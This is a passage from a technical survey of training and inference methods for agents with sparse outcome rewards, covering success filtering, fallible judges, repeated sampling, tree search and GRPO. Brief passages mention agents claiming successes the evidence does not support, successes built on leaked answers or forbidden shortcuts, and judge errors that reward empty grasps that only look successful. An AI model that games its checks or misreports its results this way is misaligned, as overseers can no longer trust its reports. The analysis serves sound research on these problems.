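The correlation is between each action's advantage under the proxy and its advantage under the true objective. A proxy can therefore do better than the true labels if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply, as long as it still favours roughly the same actions.

Russo shows both effects with 100 slot-machine arms. One special arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payoffs are rarely far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payoffs are mostly close to 0 or close to 1. The old policy chooses among all 100 at random. The figures below assume that all 99 volatile arms have the middle one of the payoff distribution shapes that Russo uses.

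| Rule for "success" | Special arm passes | Volatile arm passes | Special arm's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with probability equal to the payoff | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the faithful rule because the volatile arms often score below it. At 0.99, the special arm almost never passes and the volatile arms sometimes do, so filtering moves the policy away from the best arm. A high threshold favors actions that occasionally score very high over actions that are reliably good.

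A judge's verdict is also a proxy, so the same formula shows what its mistakes cost. Suppose the mistakes depend on whether the attempt succeeded but not on which actions the agent took. The correlation is then 1, and in a state where the policy succeeds with probability p, the formula reduces to

share of the ideal gain = (precision − p) / (1 − p)

At a 10% success rate, the Universal Verifier would preserve 87% of the gain from perfect labels, and the WebVoyager judge only 6%. At a 50% success rate, they would preserve 97% and 26%. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't reverse it.

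Judging errors that depend on the robot's actions are more dangerous. If an empty grasp looks better on camera than a real grasp in which the arm hides the mug, the correlation between the judge's scores and actual success can become negative, and filtering will teach the robot to make empty grasps. Requiring 0.8 confidence doesn't remove this risk, because it selects for attempts that look successful on camera.

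### Successes at some other task

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) that imitating successes can make a policy worse, and that repeating the process can make it worse each time. This seems to contradict Russo's later guarantee.

One method keeps every attempt by relabelling it with a task it did accomplish. If a robot told to put the mug in the sink leaves it on the drying rack instead, the attempt becomes a successful demonstration of "put the mug on the rack". The policy then learns to imitate the relabelled attempts for each instruction.

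Eysenbach and colleagues show that this amounts to two steps. The first averages the policy's behaviour over all the instructions it was following when it reached a given state. The second increases the probability of the actions that led to the relabelled outcome, exactly as in success conditioning. The second step improves on the average policy, but the average policy may be much worse than the policy following the right instruction. In their simplest example, the two steps together lower the reward by about 13%.

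An invented example shows why the two results are compatible. A robot can push a mug left or right on a slippery counter. Pushing left puts the mug in the sink 60% of the time and on the rack 40% of the time, and pushing right reverses these odds. When told "sink", the policy pushes left 90% of the time, and when told "rack", it pushes right 90% of the time. The two instructions are equally common, and the policy succeeds in 58% of its attempts.

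- **Filtering by the original instruction.** Among the attempts that were told "sink" and reached it, 93.1% pushed left. The new policy succeeds 58.6% of the time, a small improvement.
- **Relabelling.** Across both instructions, the robot pushed left half the time. Among all the attempts that ended in the sink, 60% pushed left. The new policy succeeds 52% of the time, so it has become worse.

Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the policy that generated the imitated data. With filtering by the original instruction, that is the "sink" policy. With relabelling, it is a mixture of the "sink" and "rack" policies. The guarantee still holds, because 52% is better than the 50% the mixture would achieve. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point about their method. If the system collects data for only one desired outcome, no policies are averaged and the improvement is guaranteed.

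They also propose a correction for systems that need many tasks. It trains a second policy to imitate all the data without looking at the instruction, and uses it to divide out the average:

new policy ∝ old policy × (relabelled policy / average policy)

In the mug example, the weights are 0.9 × 0.6/0.5 for pushing left and 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 for pushing right. This gives 93.1% for left, the same as filtering by the original instruction.

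Averaging does no harm if different tasks take the robot through different states or call for similar actions. On an existing benchmark of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made the distribution of actions uneven, and 62% when they made the distribution of goals uneven. Real robots seldom receive every instruction equally often, so the uneven cases may be closer to ordinary use.

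### Repeating the loop

Russo proved that each exact round helps but left open what policy repeated rounds lead to. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, October 2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. Other researchers had already proved convergence for an equivalent method, but they did not bound the number of rounds needed from the start.

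For a single decision, each round multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The robot that threw the mug half the time throws it 20% of the time after one round, 6% after two and 1.5% after three. With Russo's two slot-machine arms, the odds in favour of the better arm grow by only about 2% per round, so it takes 110 rounds for the policy to pull that arm 90% of the time and 230 to reach 99%.

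Brun and Sun prove that, for a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows at most like log(1/ε). For multi-step tasks in which later rewards count for less, their bound grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent that depends on the problem. That exponent can be large, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many rounds a real agent would need.

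The restriction to actions the initial policy sometimes took matters more in practice. An action with zero probability stays at zero, and with finite data a rare action can disappear too. If the policy tries a useful grasp once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 50 has a 95% chance of not containing it, and imitating that batch will tend to make the grasp even rarer. Success conditioning does no exploration that would bring the grasp back, so Russo suggests adding exploration when collecting the attempts.

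Another choice is how many gradient steps to take on each batch. Russo shows that if the policy takes one small step before making new attempts, the update points in the same direction as the basic policy gradient with Ψₜ = R(τ). Taking many steps on one batch instead moves the policy towards π₊ and makes fuller use of each attempt, which helps when attempts on a real robot are slow and expensive.

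### Learning from failed attempts

If the judge makes no mistakes, filtering at a 10% success rate discards at least 90% of the attempts. Some of the discarded attempts were nearly right, and many contain long stretches of good work.

An early alternative to filtering was to keep every trajectory but favor the better ones in training. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) generated training data this way for agents that use phones and websites. GPT-4o scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 for how fully it completed the task and how coherent its steps were, based on a description of the steps and the last three screenshots. The chance of drawing a trajectory for training was proportional to its score.

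This keeps the partial successes, but it is a weak filter. If 10% of the trajectories scored 5 and the rest scored 1, only 36% of the training examples would come from those that scored 5. In Russo's terms, the method labels an attempt a success with probability equal to its score divided by 5, so it improves the average score but not necessarily the completion rate. One model trained on OS-Genesis data completed 17.4% of the tasks on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, compared with 9.8% for the best alternative. But the methods also generated their tasks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded sampling.

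SEAgent instead separates the good and bad actions within an attempt. Its judge reads the whole trajectory and marks each action as useful or as the cause of a failure or pointless loop. The agent then learns to repeat the useful actions and avoid the harmful ones. If it opened the right menu and then chose the wrong setting, opening the menu still serves as a positive example.

The VS Code experiment shows what the negative examples added. All four results use the better judge:

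| Training on useful actions | Without penalty for harmful actions | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 34.8% | 37.7% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average of a group. SEAgent applies it to single actions, with a reward for matching the action that the judge approved. Assuming 69 runs in each test, the penalty helped five more runs succeed with imitation and two more with GRPO. The penalty depends on finding the action that caused the failure, which is harder than judging whether the task was done.

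*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) trained agents on simulated office and software work. Its filter requires a verified final result but allows errors along the way if the agent recovered from them. It rejects trajectories in which the agent claimed a success that the evidence didn't support. Including recoveries is useful because a policy that imitates only flawless runs never sees what to do after a command fails. However, the training loss covers the agent's own messages and commands, apparently including the mistaken ones, so the policy may also learn some of the errors.

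This filter reduced 77,729 trajectories to 24,732. Even correctly judged successes can differ in how much a particular model can learn from them, so the researchers also measured how surprising each trajectory was to the model they were about to train, and kept the middle 70% among trajectories of similar length. Dropping the most and least surprising ones improved results for all three models on all three benchmarks. The gains were at most 0.6 points out of 100 on one benchmark and between 1.5 and 7.4 points on the others.

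The other pipeline doesn't require success. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt 1,535 long command-line tasks twice each. Another model then reviewed each trajectory without being told whether it had succeeded. It kept attempts in which the agent responded sensibly to evidence, diagnosed problems and recovered from errors, even if the agent didn't finish the task. It rejected successes that relied on leaked answers or forbidden shortcuts.

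The review kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts, or 93%. On a sample of 100 tasks, the strong model's success rate was 50%. If that rate holds for all 3,070 attempts, at least 46% of the training data came from failed attempts. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on this data improved from 41.6% to 55.8% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0.

This is consistent with Russo's theorem, which concerns improvement over the policy that made the attempts. Here a weaker model imitated a stronger one, whose failures may still contain better decisions than the weaker model would have made. An agent imitating its own failures would not have this advantage. The researchers varied the teacher, the size of the student and the amount of data, but did not compare their filter with one that kept only successes, so it is also unclear whether keeping the failures helped.

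## Choosing among attempts: repeated sampling and tree search

A judge can also help after training, while an agent is doing a task for a user. The agent makes several attempts and the judge picks the one to deliver. The policy stays the same, so any improvement comes from the extra attempts and the judge's choice.

In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N attempts, the judge scores them all, and the system delivers the highest-scoring one. Sampling until acceptance takes less compute. The system delivers the first attempt that the judge passes, so the judge only has to give a yes-or-no verdict.

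When agents return a short answer, a majority vote over their attempts can also choose one, though a trained selector may do better. On long web-search tasks, the selector in *TRACE* (2026) averaged 78.6% accuracy, 3.1 percentage points above a majority vote. Voting doesn't work when the result is a booking or a mug placed in a sink, because there are no short answers to count.

### How false positives limit repeated attempts

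Let s be the share of attempts that the judge passes, and suppose the system delivers either the first accepted attempt or a random one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of delivering a success within N attempts is then

S_N = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that the judge passes at least one attempt, approaches 1 as N grows. Precision doesn't depend on N, so it sets an upper limit on what repeated attempts can achieve.

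For a web agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the Universal Verifier passes 7.7% of attempts with 88% precision, while the WebVoyager judge passes 48.1% with 16% precision.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds | Success delivered, Universal Verifier | Success delivered, WebVoyager judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% | 16% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 16% |

With the WebVoyager judge, results stop improving by ten attempts, even when the number rises to a hundred. With a single attempt, using either judge gives worse results than using none, because a judge can change the outcome only by rejecting that attempt.

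The ceiling for best-of-N is instead the share of real successes among the highest-scoring attempts, which can be higher or lower than overall precision. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several judges gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of math problems, compared with about 81% for picking among accepted answers. On graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, less than a single yes-or-no judge call.

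The formula applies to one task at a time, and some tasks are much harder than others. On average, Llama-3-8B solved a math problem in 27% of its attempts, so with ten attempts per problem it would have solved 96% of the problems if all had been equally hard. It solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Hard tasks also lead to more wrong results being delivered. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. With the Universal Verifier, ten attempts deliver a correct result on 37% of tasks and a wrong one on 7%. With a hundred attempts, those figures rise to 47% and 34%. On the impossible tasks, every attempt that passes is a false positive, and enough attempts will produce one. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, ten attempts are better than a hundred.

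### Weak and strong models

This problem was already visible in models from 2024. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, judged them by a benchmark's original unit tests, and rechecked those that passed with a much larger set of tests. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the original tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they analysed, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

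Some researchers had hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by making many attempts. Stroebl and colleagues point out that this is impossible whenever

P(correct), strong model > P(correct | passed the tests), weak model

The left side is the strong model's accuracy in one attempt, and the right side is the weak model's ceiling. In many cases, a weaker model could not match GPT-4o's accuracy in one attempt, however many attempts it made. The inequality also applies to newer models, but which pairs satisfy it depends on the tests. A judge with no false positives, such as a proof checker, removes the ceiling.

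A weaker model can have a lower false positive rate than a stronger one and still have lower precision, which is what the ceiling depends on. Iyengar reports that the original tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. GPT-4o's wrong programs were probably closer to correct, but it wrote fewer of them. If GPT-4o were right 85% of the time and Vicuna 10% (invented figures), about 95% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be correct, compared with about 88% of Vicuna's.

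If the judge gives scores, adjusting its cutoff may be enough when the policy changes. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a stronger model passed a fixed cutoff more often than wrong answers from a weaker one. After Iyengar set a separate cutoff for each answering model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19 reward models.

### Dividing compute between attempts and checks

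Each call to a judge uses compute that could have gone to another attempt. Iyengar's October 2026 paper proposes SPLIT, a method for dividing the compute budget between attempts and judge calls. SPLIT starts with a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts at each of a set of tasks. From the pilot, it estimates how much task difficulty varies, how often the judge errs and how often the judge repeats the same error. It then predicts the success rate of each plan that fits the budget and chooses the plan with the highest rate.

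On new tasks, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

A strict judge is useful only when there are other attempts to choose from. In one test on 492 software issues, a judge estimated the probability that an agent's fix was correct. When the agent had only one attempt, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two, and a stricter cutoff for four or more.

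Asking more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. On the math problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote over nine changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On the science questions, the same change added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. According to Iyengar, voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than it multiplies that of correct ones.

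### Why tree search needs more than a final verdict

Repeated sampling starts every attempt from the beginning. Tree search can return to an earlier state and continue from there. If the robot grasped the mug well but dropped it on the way to the sink, the search can go back to the moment after the grasp and try another route, which takes less work than starting over. Each node of the tree is a state, each branch is an action, and a path from the root to a leaf is a complete attempt. The search must repeatedly decide which node to extend.

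An outcome reward alone can't guide the choice between unfinished nodes, because they all have a reward of zero, whether the mug is in the gripper or on the floor. Until some branch succeeds, the search has no basis for ranking them.

Treating unfinished attempts as failures also harms training. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), a compute limit cut some search attempts short. Giving them all a reward of zero gave the lowest accuracy of the options tested, and estimating each one's value worked better.

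### Backing outcomes up a tree

One way to get such estimates is to finish several attempts from each node and pass their outcomes back up the tree. Suppose a simulated robot can grasp the mug by the handle or the rim, then carry it over the drying rack or past the tap. It runs each combination to the end twice.

| Grasp | Route | Outcomes | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | Over the rack | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
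| Handle | Past the tap | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rim | Over the rack | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rim | Past the tap | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging again gives 0.75 for the handle grasp, 0.25 for the rim grasp and 0.5 for the starting state. These numbers estimate the current policy's value function. The tree yields seven training examples from eight final outcomes, each a state with a value, without anyone labelling individual steps. With only four attempts behind each grasp, the difference between 0.75 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

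Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, build larger trees by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the root, choose the child with the highest V + c·√(log N_parent / (1 + N)) until reaching a leaf. V is the child's average outcome so far and N is its number of visits. The second term favours nodes with few visits.
2. Sample up to five different next actions from that leaf.
3. Complete one attempt from each new state and record the outcome.
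4. Update the averages of all the nodes on the path back to the root.

The tree search runs for 40 rounds on each training task, or up to 200 completed attempts. A language model then learns to predict the values of nodes with at least three visits.

The trees came from three text environments covering shopping, housework and science experiments, and the tests covered nine environments. A Llama-3-8B agent averaged 52.7 out of 100 with a single attempt. Best-of-5 selection with the trained model raised this to 61.5. Beam search keeps the five best partial attempts and samples five next actions for each. It scored 1.8 points higher than best-of-5, at 63.3, but sampled roughly five times as many actions.

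Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, back up the maximum instead of the average:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions the tree tried there, and r is zero until the end. The factor γ is 0.9, so a more distant success counts for less. In the mug example, both grasps would get the same value because each led to at least one success. The maximum estimates what the agent can achieve if it chooses well later, whereas the average estimates what the current policy will achieve. The maximum is risky in a random environment because one lucky throw would make throwing the mug look as good as placing it.

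Lin and colleagues save attempts by branching only in the early steps and by no longer extending a branch once it ends with zero reward. A good early step may therefore get a value of zero after a single failure.

At test time, the agent samples two candidate actions at each step and takes the one with the higher predicted value. On household tasks in unfamiliar settings, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent scored 67.2 with one attempt and 82.8 with this guidance. Best-of-6 with the same budget scored 69.4, even though it used the true reward to choose. In the shopping environment, guidance scored 70.3 with about 240,000 tokens per task, compared with 68.4 for best-of-N with 400,000. Guidance at each step can improve the attempts themselves, which choosing among finished attempts can't do even with a perfect judge.

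### Comparing branches during training

A third method, Tree-GRPO, uses the tree directly in reinforcement learning without training a value model (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*). It subtracts the average outcome in each attempt's tree from that attempt's outcome, divides the result by the standard deviation, and adds a similar comparison across all trees for the same question.

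In the mug example, the comparison within the tree gives each success +1 and each failure −1. The handle grasp is part of three successes and one failure, so it totals +2, and the rim grasp totals −2. The outcomes of attempts that share a step therefore add up to a signal for that step.

Branching also saves compute, because a new branch starts on average halfway through an existing attempt. With M trees and N extra branches in each, the system gets M(1 + N) attempts using about as much compute as M(1 + N/2) separate attempts. For example, two trees with two extra branches each give six attempts for about the compute of four.

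The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on questions that need several searches. Where there were several tree shapes, the table gives the best result.

| Training cost per question, in full attempts | Independent attempts | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Tree-GRPO did better with four attempts than ordinary GRPO with sixteen. On questions that usually need one search, its advantage at sixteen attempts was only half a point. Small trees give unreliable averages. Training that compared attempts only within each tree collapsed with three attempts per tree but worked with seven.

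Ji and colleagues branch at random points. *SIPO* (2026) instead favours branching at steps that were improbable under the agent's own policy, and penalises nodes that already have many branches.

These three methods got their outcomes from the environment or from comparison with a known answer. If a fallible judge scored the leaves instead, its false positives would also spread up the tree and raise the value of the steps that led to them.

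### Tree search on websites

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that search helps language model agents on realistic websites. The agent, based on GPT-4o, tried up to five actions from each page and always continued from the most promising page. GPT-4o also scored the pages, giving 1 if the task was complete, 0.5 if it was unfinished but on the right track, and 0 otherwise. The table shows results on 200 tasks.

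| What guided the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer per state | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 answers | 37.0% |
| True reward, 0 or 1 | 43.5% |

The true reward did best even though it was zero at every unfinished state, probably because the trees were small. They were at most five actions deep, and each search examined up to 20 states. An unguided search can find the goal in a tree that small, and the true reward then scores it without error. On a task of fifty steps, the search would probably use up its budget before finding the goal.

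Koh and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose among complete attempts. The success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search reached 32.0% using about as much compute as five attempts, but that is a lead of only four tasks. The 37.0% result is a clearer improvement, but its search could examine four times as many states.

*TSR* (2026) uses search to find better attempts for training. Its results on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, separate the effect of the search from that of the score. Beam search did slightly better than best-of-N when both used only the task's own reward (53.4% against 51.0%), but rose to 60.7% with a score for partial progress. A search that used the same progress score but kept only one partial attempt at a time reached 56.9%.

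*KARL* (2026) shows that a trained value model can provide that signal on harder tasks. Its search agent uses the value model to compare two continuations at each step and then to weight votes on the final answer. The agent reached 70.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure information. Parallel attempts levelled off at a lower score.

### When the agent cannot go back

Tree search requires the agent to be able to return to an earlier state. Koh and colleagues did this by resetting the website and replaying the actions that led there, since the browser's "back" button can lose typed text or the scroll position. Replay works if the same actions always lead to the same page, as in their simulator. It can fail on a live website because the site may have changed in the meantime, for example if someone else has bought the last ticket.

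Some actions, such as placing an order, also have effects that a reset can't undo. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to keep the search from taking them. This protects the user, but it also prevents the search from exploring what happens after those actions. Irreversible actions are a bigger problem when choosing among complete attempts, because every attempt has to finish before the judge scores it, so five attempts to buy a book could result in five purchases.

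A robot faces the same problem with almost every action. It can't undo breaking a plate, and someone has to put the mug back before the robot can repeat the task from the same start. False negatives also do more harm, because the robot may respond to one by taking the mug out of the sink and dropping it.

One solution is to do the search in a simulator during training, so that the agent only has to score actions in the real world. The agent in *QLASS* can work this way because it scores candidate actions before taking one and never needs to return to an earlier state. Its value model still has to be accurate outside the simulator.

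Another option is to search through predicted futures. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), a policy proposes several actions, a learned model predicts the state after each, and the process repeats to build a tree. A value function prunes the weaker paths, and states further in the future count for less. Breaking a plate in a predicted future does no real damage, but the search can favour a path that appears to work only because the world model is wrong, like the false successes of the video model in the previous section.

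### Stopping hopeless attempts early

Predicting the outcome of an unfinished attempt can save computing without any need to go back. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, published in October 2026, built a small model for this called Precog-RM. It works as follows:

1. A text encoder converts every action and observation into a vector. The agent's written reasoning is left out.
2. A small neural network condenses the sequence into one vector z.
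3. The same network processes a batch of finished attempts at the same task, whose outcomes are known. Their averages give one typical vector for success and one for failure.
4. The distances d₊ and d₋ from z to these two vectors give the predicted chance of success:

p = e^(−d₊) / (e^(−d₊) + e^(−d₋))

This is closer to a value function than to an outcome reward model, since it predicts how the attempt will end. It also needs attempts at the same task with known outcomes, so it can't help with the first attempt at a new task.

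Gill and colleagues stopped an attempt once the model was at least 90% confident of either success or failure. On customer service tasks, this stopped 45% of attempts and saved 20% of all steps. 84% of the predictions were correct, so the model was somewhat overconfident. A threshold of 80% roughly doubled the savings but lowered accuracy to 74%. On medical diagnosis tasks, predictions were close to chance at every threshold, but the 80% threshold still stopped a quarter of the attempts.

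Precog-RM was then used to train an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. It stopped attempts when it predicted either success or failure, and the predicted outcome served as the reward. When an agent is working for a user, only the predicted failures could be stopped, because a task such as a booking has to be completed to be useful.

| Stopping rule | Training compute saved | Success rate after training |
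|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | None | 35.0% |
| Cautious | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Aggressive | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Most aggressive | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The agent started at 20.8%, so the rule that saved 47.3% kept 78% of the improvement. Gill and colleagues call this result comparable to ordinary training because it lies within one standard deviation. With only three runs per rule, a real loss of three points would be hard to detect. Early stopping may also remove useful examples, such as attempts where the agent would have recovered from a bad start.

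## Reinforcement learning when reward comes only at the end

Filtering and repeated sampling need some successful attempts. So does reinforcement learning, but it can also use failures, by making the actions in them less likely. When the only reward comes at the end, the agent must first find a success (the exploration problem), and the algorithm must then determine which actions produced it (the credit assignment problem).

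### Finding a success and explaining it

A combination lock isolates the exploration problem. At each of H steps the agent must choose one right action out of K, and it receives a reward of 1 only if every choice was right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

p = 1 / K^H

so it needs K^H attempts on average. With four actions and ten steps, that is about a million attempts. Until the first success, every attempt has a reward of 0, and nine right choices look no better than none. If a signal after each step showed whether the choice was right, 40 tries would be enough.

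Opening the lock proves that every choice was right, so there is no credit assignment problem. In most tasks, success doesn't prove this. Suppose the mug robot succeeds half the time. At each of 100 steps it chooses equally often between two actions, but only the choice of grasp matters. One grasp leads to success 55% of the time and the other 45%. After 400 attempts, the difference between the two grasps is only twice its standard error. Among the 99 choices that make no difference, four or five will seem to matter just as much by chance. The robot needs more attempts or a better estimate of each action's value, whereas more exploration would help with the lock.

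### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO shows the cost of rare success very clearly. It makes G attempts from the same start and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

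When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the whole group fails with probability (1 − p)^G and succeeds with probability p^G. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, use this to calculate the average number of attempts needed for one useful group:

G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The table applies these formulas to groups of eight.

| Success rate | All fail | All succeed | Attempts per useful group |
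|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | Almost never | 104 |
| 10% | 43% | Almost never | 14 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 |
| 90% | Almost never | 43% | 14 |
| 99% | Almost never | 92% | 104 |

Larger groups still require many attempts. A useful group needs at least one success, and at a 1% success rate, finding one takes 100 attempts on average. A group of 64 fails completely 53% of the time, so getting a useful group of that size takes 135 attempts on average.

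Uneven difficulty makes the problem worse. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is 10%, but 58% of its groups contain no successes, compared with 43% if it succeeded 10% of the time on every task.

Many training systems discard groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and keep sampling until they have a full batch of mixed groups. This keeps the updates steady, but the discarded attempts still use robot time or computing. It can also stall training on easy tasks. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) stopped training on one set of robot tasks after 20 steps instead of the usual 50, because finding a group that contained a failure would have taken a long time.

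If the judge makes mistakes, training can also reward failures. Suppose the policy succeeds 1% of the time and the judge passes every success and 5% of failures. About 8% of groups then contain a real success. In another 31%, every attempt failed but the judge passed at least one. GRPO gives a lone false positive an advantage of 2.65, the same as it gives a lone real success. As with filtering, errors that favour a particular kind of failure do more harm than random ones.

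### Why middling difficulty teaches most

Even among mixed groups, the balance of successes and failures matters. In a group with c successes and m failures, each success has an advantage of √(m/c) and each failure has −√(c/m). Let v₊ be the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful attempts more likely, and v₋ the same for the failed ones. For a small step, averaging over the group gives

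update = [√(cm) / (c + m)] · (v₊ − v₋)

The factor in front is largest, at 0.5, when half the attempts succeed. It falls to 0.33 when one in eight succeeds, and to zero when all the outcomes are the same. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the squared size of the average update, and this bound contains the square of the factor.

Averaged over all groups, including those that provide no learning signal, the squared factor is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G). It peaks at a success rate of 50%, falling to 36% of that peak at a 10% success rate and 4% at a 1% success rate. A task with 50% success may not always provide the most learning signal, because the difference between v₊ and v₋ also varies. A rare success may differ from the failures in an especially informative way.

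Zhang and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on math, and over 35% of the problems produced no signal. When they compared two versions of GRPO at many points during training, the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated at −0.86 with relative test performance. This doesn't show that unsolved problems caused the lower scores, since a weaker model will also leave more problems unsolved.

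One system makes eight attempts at each problem, then makes extra attempts at the unsolved ones, a few at a time, until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. It also drops surplus attempts before updating the model. This reduced training compute by about 48% without lowering accuracy.

Rare success also gives most attempts in a mixed group negative advantages. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (*HPO*, 2026) multiply these negative advantages by a weight α between 0 and 1. They trained a small model to diagnose faults in 5G networks and measured its final reward, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise.

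| Method | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.73 |
| HPO, full weight on failures (α = 1) | 0.72 |
| HPO, reduced weight (α = 0.6) | 0.83 |
| HPO, no weight on failures (α = 0) | 0.71 |
| HPO, weight adjusted during training | 0.84 |

The adjusted weight is roughly the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch. With no weight on failures, the model's answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens, so failures still carry useful information.

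It is less certain why the lower weight helps. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so seven failures together carry only as much weight as the one success. Sana and colleagues suggest that many failures can still suppress reasoning that was partly right.

The results on unsolved problems come from math, and the results on negative updates come from network diagnosis and number puzzles. In all of these tasks, the model writes an answer rather than acting in an environment. The formulas for groups also apply to agents, but the size of the benefits may differ.

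### Starting closer to the goal

One way to make the lock easier to solve is to start the agent with nine of the ten choices already made correctly, so that it finds the last one within four tries. The agent then starts with eight choices made, and so on back to the beginning, which takes at most 40 tries in total instead of about a million. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to written reasoning by starting the model partway through a correct solution. The search then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

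Moving the starting point back in strict stages worked only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, possibly because the model overfitted to the easy early stages. Mixing all the starting points in each stage of training worked better, beating ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks.

The method needs a correct demonstration and an agent that can start in the middle of it. Both are easy with text, but on real robots and live websites, starting midway is hard for the same reasons as tree search.

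A curriculum can also order whole tasks by difficulty. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for math in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each problem, in three separate runs. The average number of attempts before the first correct answer is the problem's difficulty.
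2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems, half of them barely within the trained model's reach and half just beyond it. The trained model learns to imitate these solutions.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of difficulties that includes enough problems it can sometimes solve.

Across five models, the curriculum raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while the curriculum adds new ones. The teacher's solutions probably account for part of the gain.

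This kind of curriculum depends on having related tasks at many levels of difficulty, and on skill at the easier ones carrying over to the harder ones. Measuring difficulty also takes many attempts. Making up to 768 attempts at a math problem takes some computing, but making as many with a robot arm could take days for each task.

### Learning from the goal the agent did reach

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) uses the kind of relabelling that Eysenbach and colleagues studied for imitation, but for reinforcement learning. It stores each attempt with the goal the agent was pursuing and again with a goal it reached, so an agent that opens the wrong lock still learns how to open that one. The reached goals automatically become harder during training, because a better policy reaches more difficult states. In the paper's experiments, the method worked better with a sparse reward than with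 one designed to measure progress.

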